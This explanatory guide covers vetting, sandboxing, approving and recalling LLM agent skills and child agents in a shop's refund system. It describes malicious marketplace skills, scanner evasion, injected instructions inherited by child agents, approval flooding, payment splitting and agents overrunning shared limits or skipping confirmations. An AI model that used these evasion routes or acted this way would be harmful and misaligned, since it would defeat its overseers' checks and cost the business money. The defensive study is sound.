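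*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) describes a system that tests whether each skill runs and has a "teacher" model judge whether it is any good. Removing the teacher's review lowered performance by 11.5 points, because the library filled up with skills that ran properly but didn't help. Removing both checks lowered it further.

These results support checking skills, but the checks were automatic, so the results don't measure the downside of waiting two days for a person to review a skill. They also measure task success rather than safety. The store-credit skill might raise the agent's success rate even if it is unsafe.

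An owner with nobody to review skills can instead tell the agent to distrust claims inside retrieved skills and copy only the code it needs. When Wu and colleagues added this instruction, harmful copying fell to at most 6.7% of tasks in every test group, with no significant loss in completed tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that a task counted as completed if the agent submitted any answer within 15 steps, right or wrong. The instruction also reduced copying of harmless code by up to 11.7 percentage points. It works only if the model follows it, so the signed store is the better choice for an agent that handles money.

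### Changes that a rule could approve

Software outside the agent can approve some kinds of change by a written rule, so a person doesn't need to examine every change. The software signs the changes it approves with a separate key that is valid only for those kinds of change.

*FINSKILLOPS* (2026) has a clear example, for a system that answers questions about companies' financial filings. A new skill enters the library only if it meets three conditions:

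1. Accuracy on the kind of question it targets goes up.
2. No answer in a protected set of earlier correct answers becomes wrong.
3. The skill never activates on control questions outside its scope.

The rule would reject a skill that raised the number of correct answers from 80 to 84 in 100 but made one protected answer wrong. This is a good rule for quality, but the shop would need a fourth condition, that the skill adds no tool, key, destination or spending power.

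| Proposed change | Could a rule approve it? |
|---|---|
| Lower a refund limit | Yes, if the rule compares the two numbers |
| Archive a skill that nobody has used for 30 days | Usually, because the owner can restore it |
| Correct the shop's opening hours | Yes, if the new hours match a list that staff maintain |
| Add a skill that only looks up orders | Perhaps, after tests, if it uses existing tools and sends nothing outside |
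| Reword an instruction | Only if the rule can establish that the meaning hasn't changed |
| Add a script, service or key, raise a limit or remove an approval step | No |

OpenClaw already archives unused skills automatically. Although this only removes skills, it can increase risk if a skill contains a restriction. For example, if the shop's rule about photographing broken goods is in a skill that nobody used in a quiet month, archiving that skill could make refunds easier to get. Restrictions should therefore be in the gateway's rules or the agent's standing instructions.

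Rewording is harder to approve by rule. Once a day, OpenClaw shortens one overlong skill. It copies the sections it moves word for word and requires the main file to shrink by at least 20%. A separate model call then checks whether the rewrite has dropped, weakened or added any rules. If problems remain after one repair, OpenClaw leaves the skill unchanged. These precautions are sensible for a low-stakes skill, such as a packing checklist. In a skill that decides who gets a refund, losing one "not" could be expensive, and a person can compare two short versions in a few minutes.

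The shop can also let a skill start low-stakes work before full approval. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) admits new skills as "apprentices" after they pass its tests, uses their results to revise them, and only later treats them as established. The shop's apprentice skill could draft replies for staff to send, or handle refunds up to $10 from an account holding $100. The reviewer would sign a version valid only within those limits, and the agent would need a new signature to exceed them.

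## Testing a tool or skill before activation

Before anyone signs a skill, the organization can run a series of tests on it, quickest first, so that reviewers don't have to read every skill from scratch. The first tests can catch an obvious fault in a fraction of a second, when a reviewer might have spent ten minutes on it. The skill stays in quarantine throughout testing.

### Files, downloads and permissions

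The simplest test compares the package's files with a written format. ClawHub accepts only certain file types and excludes archives and compiled programs. *The sorry state of skill distribution*, a study of skill scanners by the security company Trail of Bits, describes this restriction as a significant barrier to attackers that barely limits what a skill can do. The shop could go further and accept only plain text and one scripting language. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and found scripts in 44% of those on ClawHub and in only 12% to 16% of those from other sources, so a strict rule would turn away few useful skills. The program that checks the format can also look for passwords and keys that an author left in the files. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 that still worked. A format check doesn't assess the instructions in a permitted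 file. It should block any skill that contains a working key or a file that the later tests can't read.

Next, the shop checks everything the skill would fetch from elsewhere. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. In 86.3% of them, the harm came through a fake prerequisite, a program that the user or agent had to install before the skill would work. A rule allowing installs only from an approved list would have stopped most of these attacks. But two accounts published 81% of the skills, so the next large campaign may look quite different.

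A safe skill can also become harmful if someone else takes over code it depends on. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that depended on seven abandoned code repositories. A stranger could have registered the repositories' names and published new code under them. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. The shop should therefore keep its own copy of each dependency, at a fixed version. A skill that downloads code while it runs, or doesn't specify a fixed version of each dependency, should fail the test. This test won't find harmful code that the author put in the skill itself.

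The third test compares the skill's purpose with the tools it requests. It looks for tools that the agent may not use and for permitted tools that the skill doesn't need. A skill that answers questions about opening hours shouldn't request the refund tool.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes two skills on ClawHub whose ratings depended on how well their descriptions disclosed what they did. One copies meeting notes to the user's computer through the user's existing login. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawHub rated it clean because its description explained this behavior. The other controls a television device and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. ClawHub rated it suspicious because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, which its description didn't make clear.

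Any permission that the description doesn't explain should block activation. This test can't catch misuse of a permission that the skill needs. For example, an email skill has to send email, and one malicious email skill secretly copied every message to an attacker.

### What automated scanners catch

A scanner reads a skill's files without running them. Some scanners look for known patterns, and others ask a language model whether the skill seems harmful. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those that caused the intended harm in a sandbox.

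| Scanner | Share of malicious skills it caught | Harmless skills it flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs | 21.6% | 4 |

The scanners that use a language model catch more malicious skills because they can interpret the instructions as well as the code. They also flag many harmless skills, since installing a helper program or asking for a token can be an ordinary step or part of an attack. These scanners do worse when only the instructions are harmful. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with malicious code but 74.8% of those that relied on instructions alone.

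Different scanners also flag different skills. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a pattern-matching scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three agreed on only 0.69%. ClawHub's own automated review had judged 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of them, SkillSpector flagged 14, and none of the three flagged 50. (No person had checked these verdicts for the published data, so they aren't a reliable count of malicious skills.)

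A "malicious" verdict should block activation. A "suspicious" one should block it until a person finds the reason, and a clean one should only send the skill on to the next test.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If a scanner caught 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, it would flag about 149 malicious skills and 4,911 harmless ones in that set.

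- It catches 0.95 × 157 ≈ 149 malicious skills.
- It flags 0.05 × 98,223 ≈ 4,911 harmless ones.
- The share of its flags that are right is 149 ÷ (149 + 4,911), or about 3%.

If every flagged skill went through a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 142 malicious skills and 246 harmless ones would fail both. About 37% of the remaining flags would then be correct. A reviewer would have 388 skills to read instead of 5,060, but the number of malicious skills that escape detection would rise from about 8 to about 15.

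The measured rates of two real scanners give very different results on the same 98,380 skills.

| Test | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed scanner | 149 | 4,911 | 3% |
| Assumed scanner, then a second independent test | 142 | 246 | 37% |
| Sentry's measured rates | 154 | 23,009 | 0.7% |
| VirusTotal's measured rates | 34 | 98 | 26% |

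The calculation for two tests depends heavily on whether they are independent of each other. If both scanners flag any skill that reads a key, the second will repeat the first one's false alarms. If they look for different kinds of harm, requiring both to flag a skill before blocking it could let most malicious skills through. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawHub judged malicious, so a rule that required flags from both SkillSpector and VirusTotal would have stopped at most 14 of them. The second test should therefore check for the same suspected harm as the first, using a different kind of evidence.

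Holzbauer and colleagues compared flagged skills with the software projects around them. After the comparison, only 15 of the 2,887 flagged cases still looked suspicious, and each check cost about one cent. Two people examined 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them harmless. These results are encouraging, but an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, and nobody knows how many of the 2,872 cleared cases were safe.

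How often a scanner's flags are right depends on the share of skills that are malicious as well as on the scanner itself. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. At that rate, about 83% of the assumed scanner's flags would be right. Test sets can mislead because their share of malicious skills may be higher than a registry's. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) uses 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, and on such a set 95% of the assumed scanner's flags would be right.

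A shop can tolerate a false-alarm rate that would overwhelm a marketplace. If a shop's twelve agents each propose one skill a day, a 5% rate means about four false alarms a week. A person can review every flag, so the shop has no reason to release flagged skills automatically.

### A run with false credentials

The next test is to run the skill in a sandbox and record what it does. Liu and colleagues ran each skill in its own container, an isolated part of a computer, and planted fake keys where a malicious skill would look for them. They recorded network traffic, changes to files and requests to the operating system. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds.

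Pattern-matching and a language model flagged 4,287 of the 98,380 skills, and 762 of those did something suspicious in the sandbox. Two researchers then confirmed 157 as malicious. That was about 21% of the skills that looked suspicious in the sandbox, compared with 3.7% of those flagged in the first stage. The whole process took about 72 hours on one large server, so running each of the shop's skills once or twice would take very little server time.

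The shop's sandbox needs a fake payment service as well as fake keys, or the test could pay out real money. Any of three results should block activation: a fake key appears in outgoing traffic, the skill contacts an address it didn't declare, or the skill changes something outside its task.

A sandbox can only record what the skill does during the test. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the flagged skills that they hadn't confirmed as malicious. In 93.2% they found code that waits for a condition that the 60-second run didn't produce, and another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions. The researchers treat 157 as a minimum, although code that never ran isn't proof of malice. If many of the 413 are harmful, the base rate in the calculation above is far too low.

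### The same tasks with and without the skill

To see how a skill changes the agent's behaviour, the shop can give the agent the same tasks with and without the skill, keeping the model, tools and starting data the same. A clean sandbox run doesn't show this. As well as comparing results, the shop can check whether the agent with the skill uses more tools, stops asking for confirmation, or agrees to things it used to refuse. The tasks need to include some that the agent should refuse, because Chen and colleagues cite evidence that experience gathered from harmless tasks can make web agents and robots less safe.

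Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*, describe SkillTester, a tool that makes this kind of comparison. It gives each task a score for usefulness:

- 0 if the agent didn't use the skill, or failed with it.
- 100 if the agent succeeded with the skill and failed without it.
- Between 20 and 100 if it succeeded both ways, depending on the cost.

In the last case, SkillTester compares resource use (text processed and time taken). If *r* is resource use with the skill divided by resource use without it, the basic score is 50 − 25 log₂ *r*. Equal use gives 50, half gives 75, and double gives 25, which an adjustment raises to 35 because the agent still succeeded. The skill's overall usefulness is the average score across tasks.

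The first rule is sensible because, without it, a skill that the agent ignored would get credit for the model's own ability. But SkillTester runs each task only once in each condition, and a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next for no visible reason. The shop should repeat each task several times.

SkillTester tests security separately, using three groups of requests designed to provoke unsafe actions, use of forbidden resources and leaks of sensitive data. It averages the three pass rates and labels a score of 100 "Pass", 80 or more "Caution", and anything lower "Risky". The average can hide a serious fault. A skill that passed every test in the first two groups but leaked data in half of the third would score (100 + 100 + 50) ÷ 3 ≈ 83 and be labelled "Caution" rather than "Risky". The shop should block a skill after a single credential leak, whatever its average.

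These security tests are also run only with the skill, so they can't show whether the skill made the agent less careful. The shop can fix this by also running them without it. SkillTester's report has no measured results, and the scores in its example are hypothetical, so it is unknown how well its scores predict trouble.

### How agents check the skills they write

Some systems already test an agent's new skills automatically. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that practises tasks on a website and turns successful attempts into small programs. Software checks each program for common coding mistakes, and a language model rewrites any program that contains them. The system then runs the program, using a language model to make up suitable inputs and judge whether the task succeeded. With these programs, an agent's success rate on 57 tasks on live websites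 rose by 39.8% in relative terms.

Agent Skill Induction, by Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, repeats the task that inspired the skill. It first rewrites the agent's earlier steps so that they use the new skill. It also removes any later steps, because otherwise the agent might simply repeat the answer it had already found. The agent then has to finish the task, and the system keeps the skill only if it passes three checks:

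1. A language model judges that the agent completed the task.
2. The agent used at least one new skill.
3. Every use of a skill changed something on the website.

New skills passed the checks in only 15.6% of turns. The agent completed 40.4% of tasks on a standard benchmark, compared with 32.7% for the same model without skills. The researchers credit much of the gain to the checks.

Neither system tests for safety, so even the store-credit skill could pass.

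Repeating a task also takes time and can have effects of its own. In the shop, repeating a real refund would pay the customer twice. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) left out this check when it adapted Agent Skill Induction, because its experiment didn't allow repeated tasks. A good test would also vary the conditions, since a skill may work only on the case that produced it. *Work2Skill* (2026) tests skills on altered tasks and with a different model from the one that wrote them.

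### The person who decides

Human review comes last because it takes the most time. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills that researchers confirmed by hand, but they didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

A person can decide whether the shop wants an agent to do this at all, which none of the earlier tests covers. Whether store credit is a fair answer to a late parcel, for example, is a business decision. The reviewer should read the actual instructions, the network record and the comparison results, and should reject the skill if any behaviour remains unexplained. In Liu and colleagues' audit, two people reviewed each skill separately and had to agree before calling it malicious. They disagreed on nine skills, and settled those only after examining further evidence, such as recordings of network traffic.

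People easily miss small changes in familiar text. One malicious skill in that audit was a copy of a legitimate skill of more than 480 lines, with three lines added. The review screen for a revised skill should therefore show exactly what has changed since the approved version.

### Why passing is not proof of safety

Suppose a skill that issues refunds completes 60 test runs without a fault. If it failed an average of once in 20 runs, it would have about a 5% chance of a clean record, because 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046. So 60 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 5%, but at 20 refunds a day, even a 4% rate would mean a bad refund most days. The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that failures happen at random. An attacker can break these assumptions by making the skill fail only under a condition that the tests never produce.

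Attackers can also run the public scanners and revise a skill after each rejection. In June 2026, Trail of Bits reported getting malicious skills past several public scanners.

Trail of Bits concludes that owners shouldn't leave the decision to a scanner. It advises them to:

- know where each skill and dependency comes from, and treat public skill repositories as untrusted code;
- use a curated collection, which for an organisation means its own approved list, drawn from sources it trusts;
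- pin each skill to a specific version, so that a later change can't arrive unnoticed;
- control who may add or update skills;
- keep the number of ways in for an attacker small.

The company strongly discourages using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work. It recommends its own curated collection among others, but the advice doesn't depend on choosing that one. Security specialists have long given the same advice about ordinary software. At the shop, staff therefore copy a chosen version into the quarantine store, and the refund agent can't install anything from a marketplace.

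Trail of Bits submitted changes to Cisco's scanner that add a strict format check and fuller scanning of two more programming languages, but says they don't protect against harmful instructions in a correctly formatted skill. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a newer design that combines fixed rules with several language models, each checking for a different kind of problem. Customers can block downloads of any skill the scanner rates malicious. However, the scanner is still in beta, and JFrog's undated documentation gives no detection rates, so the documentation is weak evidence that scanners have improved since June.

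### Testing skills together

*Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) showed that skills that pass review individually can be harmful together. The shop therefore has to test sets of skills as well as single ones.

Testing before activation can't cover every combination of skills. A library of 30 skills has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible groups of three. Scanning the whole library for risky combinations is quick but produces many false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports 449 warnings about groups of skills in one library. Most come from a rule that flags any two skills with complementary triggers, and a single warning covers nearly every skill that reads data.

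Testing the sets of skills that the agent uses is more practical. The library's search log records which skills the agent loads together for a task. When a new skill arrives, staff can run it with existing skills that handle similar cases or use the same tools, then check the final result, such as the total paid to each customer. The shop can also limit how many skills the agent loads at once, which leaves fewer combinations to test.

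### One skill, from submission to decision

Suppose one of the refund agents proposes a skill that checks the courier's tracking record and refunds the order if the parcel is more than ten days late. The skill consists of one page of instructions and one script.

| Test | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Files and format | Two readable files and no keys | Continues |
| Dependencies | The script downloads the newest version of a date library each time it runs | Fails. The agent submits version 2, with a stored copy of the library |
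| Purpose and permissions | Uses order look-up, courier tracking and refunds, all explained and already permitted | Continues |
| Scanning | "Suspicious", because the script reads a key and contacts an outside service | A person confirms that the key and the address both belong to the courier's service, and the skill continues |
| Sandbox | 20 runs contact only the courier's test address, and no false key leaves | Continues |
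| Comparison | More correct results, but fewer requests for confirmation | Fails |
| Use with other skills | Some customers receive two refunds | Fails |

For the comparison, staff take 40 old cases and run each one three times with the skill and three times without. The agent gets 108 of 120 runs right with the skill and 93 without it. It refuses unjustified claims equally often in both sets. But 30 runs in each set involve refunds above $500, which need the owner's confirmation. The agent asks for confirmation in all 30 without the skill but in only 24 with it, because the skill includes an instruction to "refund at once" when tracking confirms a delay. The gateway would still hold those refunds for approval, but the shop doesn't want to rely on the gateway alone.

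The double refunds appear when a parcel is both late and damaged. The late-parcel skill refunds the order, and then the damaged-goods skill refunds it again, although each skill is correct by itself.

The agent writes version 3, which asks for confirmation where the shop's rules require it and checks for earlier refunds. Staff repeat every test from the beginning, because a small correction can introduce a new fault. This time the agent asks for confirmation in all 30 runs, and 30 runs with the damaged-goods skill produce no double refunds. Thirty clean runs can't rule out a fault that appears once in every ten or twenty, so the reviewer approves the skill with a low limit and records the decision:

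> Version 3 of the late-parcels skill is approved for 30 days, for use by one refund agent, and the signature covers this exact version. The gateway limits refunds to $40 each and $200 a day in total. The agent produced more correct results with the skill than without it, and the sandbox test found no undeclared connections or lost credentials. The scanner's warning concerned the courier's own key. An unpinned library version, skipped confirmations and double refunds have been corrected. The skill has not been tested on parcels sent abroad, with other models, or alongside skills other than the damaged-goods skill. It must be tested again if the model, the script, the courier's service or the damaged-goods skill changes. It must be withdrawn if any customer receives two refunds for one order or if it contacts a new address.

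## Approving child agents and recalling what was approved

A child agent is harder to approve than a skill. A signature on a skill covers a fixed set of files, but a parent agent usually writes its child's instructions when starting it, and they can be different each time. The child also has its own memory, credentials and lifetime, and it may start further agents. An owner who has approved the refund agent hasn't yet decided any of this for its child agents.

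Child agents can get broad access by default. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) found in *When Child Inherits* that a child agent in OpenClaw started with a copy of its parent's conversation and login details. It could also use nearly every tool, including the command line, but not the tool for starting more agents. If an attacker had planted an instruction in the parent's conversation, the child received it too, and kept it even after it was removed from the parent. One child could also stop another child's work. The researchers reproduced these faults with models from five other companies, so switching models wouldn't fix them.

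*EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for agents that run on small models. By default, child agents inherit their parent's tools, up to five run in parallel, and they can be nested three levels deep. If the limit of five applied to each parent separately, one agent could have 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants.

### What the request should state

According to *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a record of delegation should show who grants the authority, who receives it, its scope, budget and period of validity, and the grant it came from. A request for a child agent also needs to cover the agent's instructions, memory and right to start other agents. For the claim over the broken kettle, the request might look like this.

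| Entry | Courier-claim child |
|---|---|
| Parent | Refund agent 7 |
| Task | File one claim for order 1187 |
| Instructions | Version 2 of the "courier claim" template, with the order number filled in |
| Model | The exact version |
| Memory | The order and the customer's photographs, but not the parent's conversation |
| Tools and credentials | The courier's claim form, with a separate token |
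| Spending | None |
| Lifetime | Until the claim is in, and two hours at most |
| Further agents | None |

The gateway should look up the parent's permissions in its own records, because a compromised parent could misstate them. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents that extend themselves, takes this approach.

### Who decides when requests come quickly

If each of the shop's twelve agents starts ten children an hour, a reviewer gets a request every 30 seconds. South warns that people who face thousands of requests will approve them by reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after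 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than a shop owner because they weren't working on their own projects. But a shop owner's attention probably also declines over a long session.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People may examine plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Either explanation is a reason to have a person approve the "courier claim" template once and let software decide on each child agent that follows it.

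The software can first apply a fixed rule about permissions, then use a classifier to judge whether the child's task fits what the owner asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier has to check the task as the parent hands it over, because the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside the child. Anything the parent requests then looks authorised. The classifier checks again when the child returns its results, in case the child was hijacked by something it read, but this check only adds a warning.

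In an earlier test, the same classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A person should therefore still decide on any request for spending power, a new kind of credential or the right to start more agents. The gateway should also limit how many requests an agent can send that person. In tests for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding the approver with requests always got a bad action through when there was no limit, and about half the time when there was one.

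In the first sample of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved actions one at a time. Only 16 participants wrote rules, so the true gap could be about 10 to 40 points. The shop should test its template on old requests before relying on it.

### What a child may inherit

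A child agent should receive only what its parent holds, the owner allows for children, and the task needs. In symbols, child = parent ∩ allowed for children ∩ task, where ∩ keeps only the items that appear in every list.

Suppose the parent agent is allowed to read mail, send mail and pay up to $500. The owner lets child agents read mail and pay up to $50. The task requires permission to read and send mail.

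| | Read mail | Send mail | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent holds | Yes | Yes | Up to $500 |
| Owner allows for children | Yes | No | Up to $50 |
| Task asks for | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Child receives** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

The child can read mail and draft a reply, but the parent has to send it. The gateway could also refuse the whole request, as *L3M* does when a child asks for more permissions than its parent has. Refusing is better when the child can't do its job without the missing permission, because otherwise it may look for another way to send the mail.

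*Metis* (2026) uses a similar formula for tools and then removes any on a forbidden list, but it treats a missing list of permitted tools as no restriction. If the task's list were missing in the example above, the child could pay up to $50, which nobody had requested. A missing list should leave the child with no permissions.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies the rule at a gateway each time one agent delegates to another. The permitted resources, actions and kinds of data can only shrink along the chain, while the forbidden combinations of actions accumulate. For example, the shop could forbid reading customer records and sending mail outside the company in the same session. The gateway keeps one history for the whole chain, so a parent couldn't get around the ban by having a child read the records.

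Muruaga's software gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight links. It allowed 23 and refused 76. Muruaga designed these tests, so they mainly show that the software follows its design.

Results on public benchmarks were more mixed. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use tools, the software blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one combination from the list of forbidden combinations, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the attacks meant to do direct harm got through, because each needed only a single permitted action. The controls also blocked legitimate work. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents can finish ordinary tasks while under attack, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and 13.9 points without it.

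The history covers only one session, so an agent could read the records in one session and send the mail in the next.

### One limit for all the children

Suppose a later task does involve payments, and the parent starts ten children that may each pay up to $50. Together they can spend $500, even if each stays within its limit. If the parent also keeps its own $500, the total is $1,000, and it rises with each additional child. Muruaga proves that the potential damage never grows along a chain, but the proof doesn't cover several children working in parallel.

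The shop can give all ten children one shared limit, say $100. The gateway keeps the balance and deducts each payment before releasing it. If three children have paid $30 each, $10 remains for the whole group. The gateway must check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step, or two children could both spend the same $10.

Another method is to divide the money beforehand. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires a parent's own costs plus all its children's budgets to fit within the parent's budget. Software can check this before any model runs. If $100 is divided equally among ten children, each gets $10 and can spend it even after losing contact with the central balance. But no child can pay a $40 refund, even if the others have spent nothing.

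The budget arithmetic needs testing too. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts a child's share from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $500 could have given a child −$50 and ended up with $550.

Telling agents about a shared limit doesn't ensure that they stay within it. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave a team of three agents a joint limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded it in all five runs, and in four out of five when the agents could see the running count. When the surrounding software refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20. Five runs of one task are too few to estimate how often teams exceed a shared limit. A total limit also stops an agent from getting a large payment through by splitting it into small ones. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, this worked every time unless there was a total limit, which always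 prevented it.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* how timeouts can cause overspending even when the balance seems correct. Suppose two child agents have $50 each, and one spends its share. The other sends a $50 payment but gets no reply. The controller assumes the payment failed and makes the $50 available again, and the first child spends it. If the original payment then goes through, the two children will have spent $150 from a $100 budget.

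Zhu and Wang propose keeping an uncertain payment charged to the budget until reliable evidence shows whether it happened. This prevented overspending in all their tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, though these were small experiments without real payment services. However, the shop may have to leave $50 unused for days while it waits to find out.

### Widening use in steps

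The late-parcels skill started with one refund agent and a limit of $200 a day. The shop can extend its use gradually, and introduce new tools and kinds of child agent the same way. Staff should write down the test for each step before the step begins, so that they aren't tempted to lower the standard later.

| Step | Late-parcels skill | Gift-card tool | Courier-claim child | Test before the next step |
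|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only use | Recommends refunds, which staff then make | Looks up balances | Drafts claims, which staff then file | Staff agree with 50 results in a row |
| Small limits | Refunds of up to $40, and $200 a day | Credits of up to $10 | Files claims of up to $40, one child at a time | 100 cases without an unjustified payment or claim |
| Few users | Three refund agents | Three refund agents | Three children with one shared limit | Two weeks without a serious fault, and a successful practice stop |
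| Wider use | All twelve agents | All twelve agents | Any of the twelve agents may start one | A new review every three months |

The number of cases depends on how much risk the shop will accept. A skill that made a bad payment in 3% of cases would have about a 5% chance of making none in 100 cases, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. Ruling out a 1% fault rate with the same confidence would take about 300 cases. The daily limit allows only five $40 refunds, so 300 cases would take 60 days, but the skill's approval lasts for 30. The shop can reasonably settle for 100 cases at this step because the limit also caps losses at $200 a day.

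Chen and colleagues caution that success shows an update is useful but doesn't authorise its wider use. A hundred good refunds within the country are little evidence about refunds for parcels sent abroad, which the reviewer had noted as untested. Before each step, staff should therefore check what is new about it as well as the results of the previous one. After a serious fault, they should return the item to an earlier step.

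A company can also introduce a new check in stages. Muruaga's check on whether an action fits the declared task has one mode that only records violations, one that adds a warning and one that blocks them. Muruaga suggests starting with the milder modes while staff improve the task descriptions, but blocking forbidden combinations from the first day. Unsuitable actions still go through until the task check is set to block them, so the agent's other limits need to be strict.

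### Permissions that expire

An agent often needs a permission for only one step of a task but keeps it until the end. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a system designed to prevent this in coding agents. In one example, an agent changes a program's timeout setting. It starts with access to one code file and its test, then requests permission to edit a second file. PORTICO gives it a temporary reference that the editing tool accepts. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the reference, and any later attempt to use it fails. The agent can't extend the permission by claiming it is still working, because PORTICO acts only on trusted events, such as test results.

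Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions but never withdrew them. When an agent tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended, PORTICO refused in all 10 runs, while the other version allowed it every time. In six tests of writing after permission should have ended, PORTICO blocked all six writes and the other version allowed them all. The experiments deliberately provoked this late use, so they show that expiry works but don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

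PORTICO also made agents less successful. On one set of tasks they completed 161 of 185, compared with 180 for agents with a fixed list of permitted tools. Some permissions were too narrow, and in other cases the agent had no way to request what it needed.

The shop can set a child's permission to expire at an event or a time limit, whichever comes first. For example, the courier-claim child loses its token when the courier accepts the claim or after two hours. A child's permission also shouldn't last longer than its parent's.

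Saved approvals can defeat these controls by applying outside the context in which they were given. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which stored a lasting approval as a general rule without the task, project or reason behind it. The rule then allowed matching commands in later sessions and other projects. An approval saved with an "always allow" button should include those details and an end date.

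### Changes that require a new review

The approval of a tool or child-agent template should cover one exact version, as a skill's signature does. Muruaga's system applies this rule even to single actions. It computes a fingerprint from the action, its target and its details, and the approval works once and fails if any of these change. But software can't detect every relevant change.

| What changes | Can software detect it? |
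|---|---|
| A file in a skill or template | Yes, by comparing fingerprints each time it loads |
| A dependency | Yes, if the shop keeps its own copy. A program downloaded during the run may change unnoticed |
| A remote tool's description | Yes, if the gateway compares it with the approved text at each connection |
| A remote tool's behaviour, with the same description | Not from the description. Regular test calls may reveal it |
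| The underlying model | Only if the provider reports an exact version. Otherwise, repeated tests may reveal it |

Remote tool descriptions need particular care because the framework adds them to the model's input. The company that runs the gift-card service could add "offer credit before a refund" to its description, and the shop's agent might follow it even though no file at the shop had changed. The gateway should block the tool until someone has read the new text.

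A model can also change without notice. Santos-Grueiro accessed the main test model through a routing service that might choose a different provider on a later run, so the experiment's records include the model name returned with each reply. The shop should ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one. When the provider plans to retire that version, staff should repeat the tests on its replacement before switching, or every approval could lapse on the same day.

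A parent agent writes part of the instructions anew for each child, so the instructions' fingerprint will never match an earlier one. The shop can fix the template's wording and limit what the parent puts in the blanks, for example to an order number. If the parent adds free text, the classifier has to check that text for each child.

### Recalling a skill

Some harmful skills will pass review, so the shop needs a way to recall them.

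1. **Withdraw the signature.** The code itself stays mathematically valid, so the reviewer marks the version as withdrawn in the approval log. The library then stops returning it.
2. **Block the version at the gateway.** Agents that have already loaded the skill still have its text. The library's search log identifies those runs, and the gateway refuses their payments until staff restart them without the skill.
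3. **Find copies and descendants.** Fingerprints reveal exact copies, and the records of origin reveal descendants. Staff repeat the search for each descendant, because it may have descendants of its own.
4. **Recheck the work.** Staff use the logs to find what agents did with the skill and its descendants.

Running child agents also need attention, because they may have copied the text from their parent. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawn information, which a child must check before using anything in its memory. The framework should run that check rather than the model, since a compromised model might skip it.

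Suppose staff discover that version 2 of the damaged-goods skill treats a customer's promise to send a photograph as if the photograph had arrived. The records of origin list three skills derived from that version. Staff suspend all four skills and then read them.

| Skill | Connection | What staff find | Decision | Refunds made with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods, version 2 | The recalled skill | The faulty rule | Withdrawn | 240 |
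| Missing parts | Its author had read the damaged-goods skill | The same rule, copied | Withdrawn | 60 |
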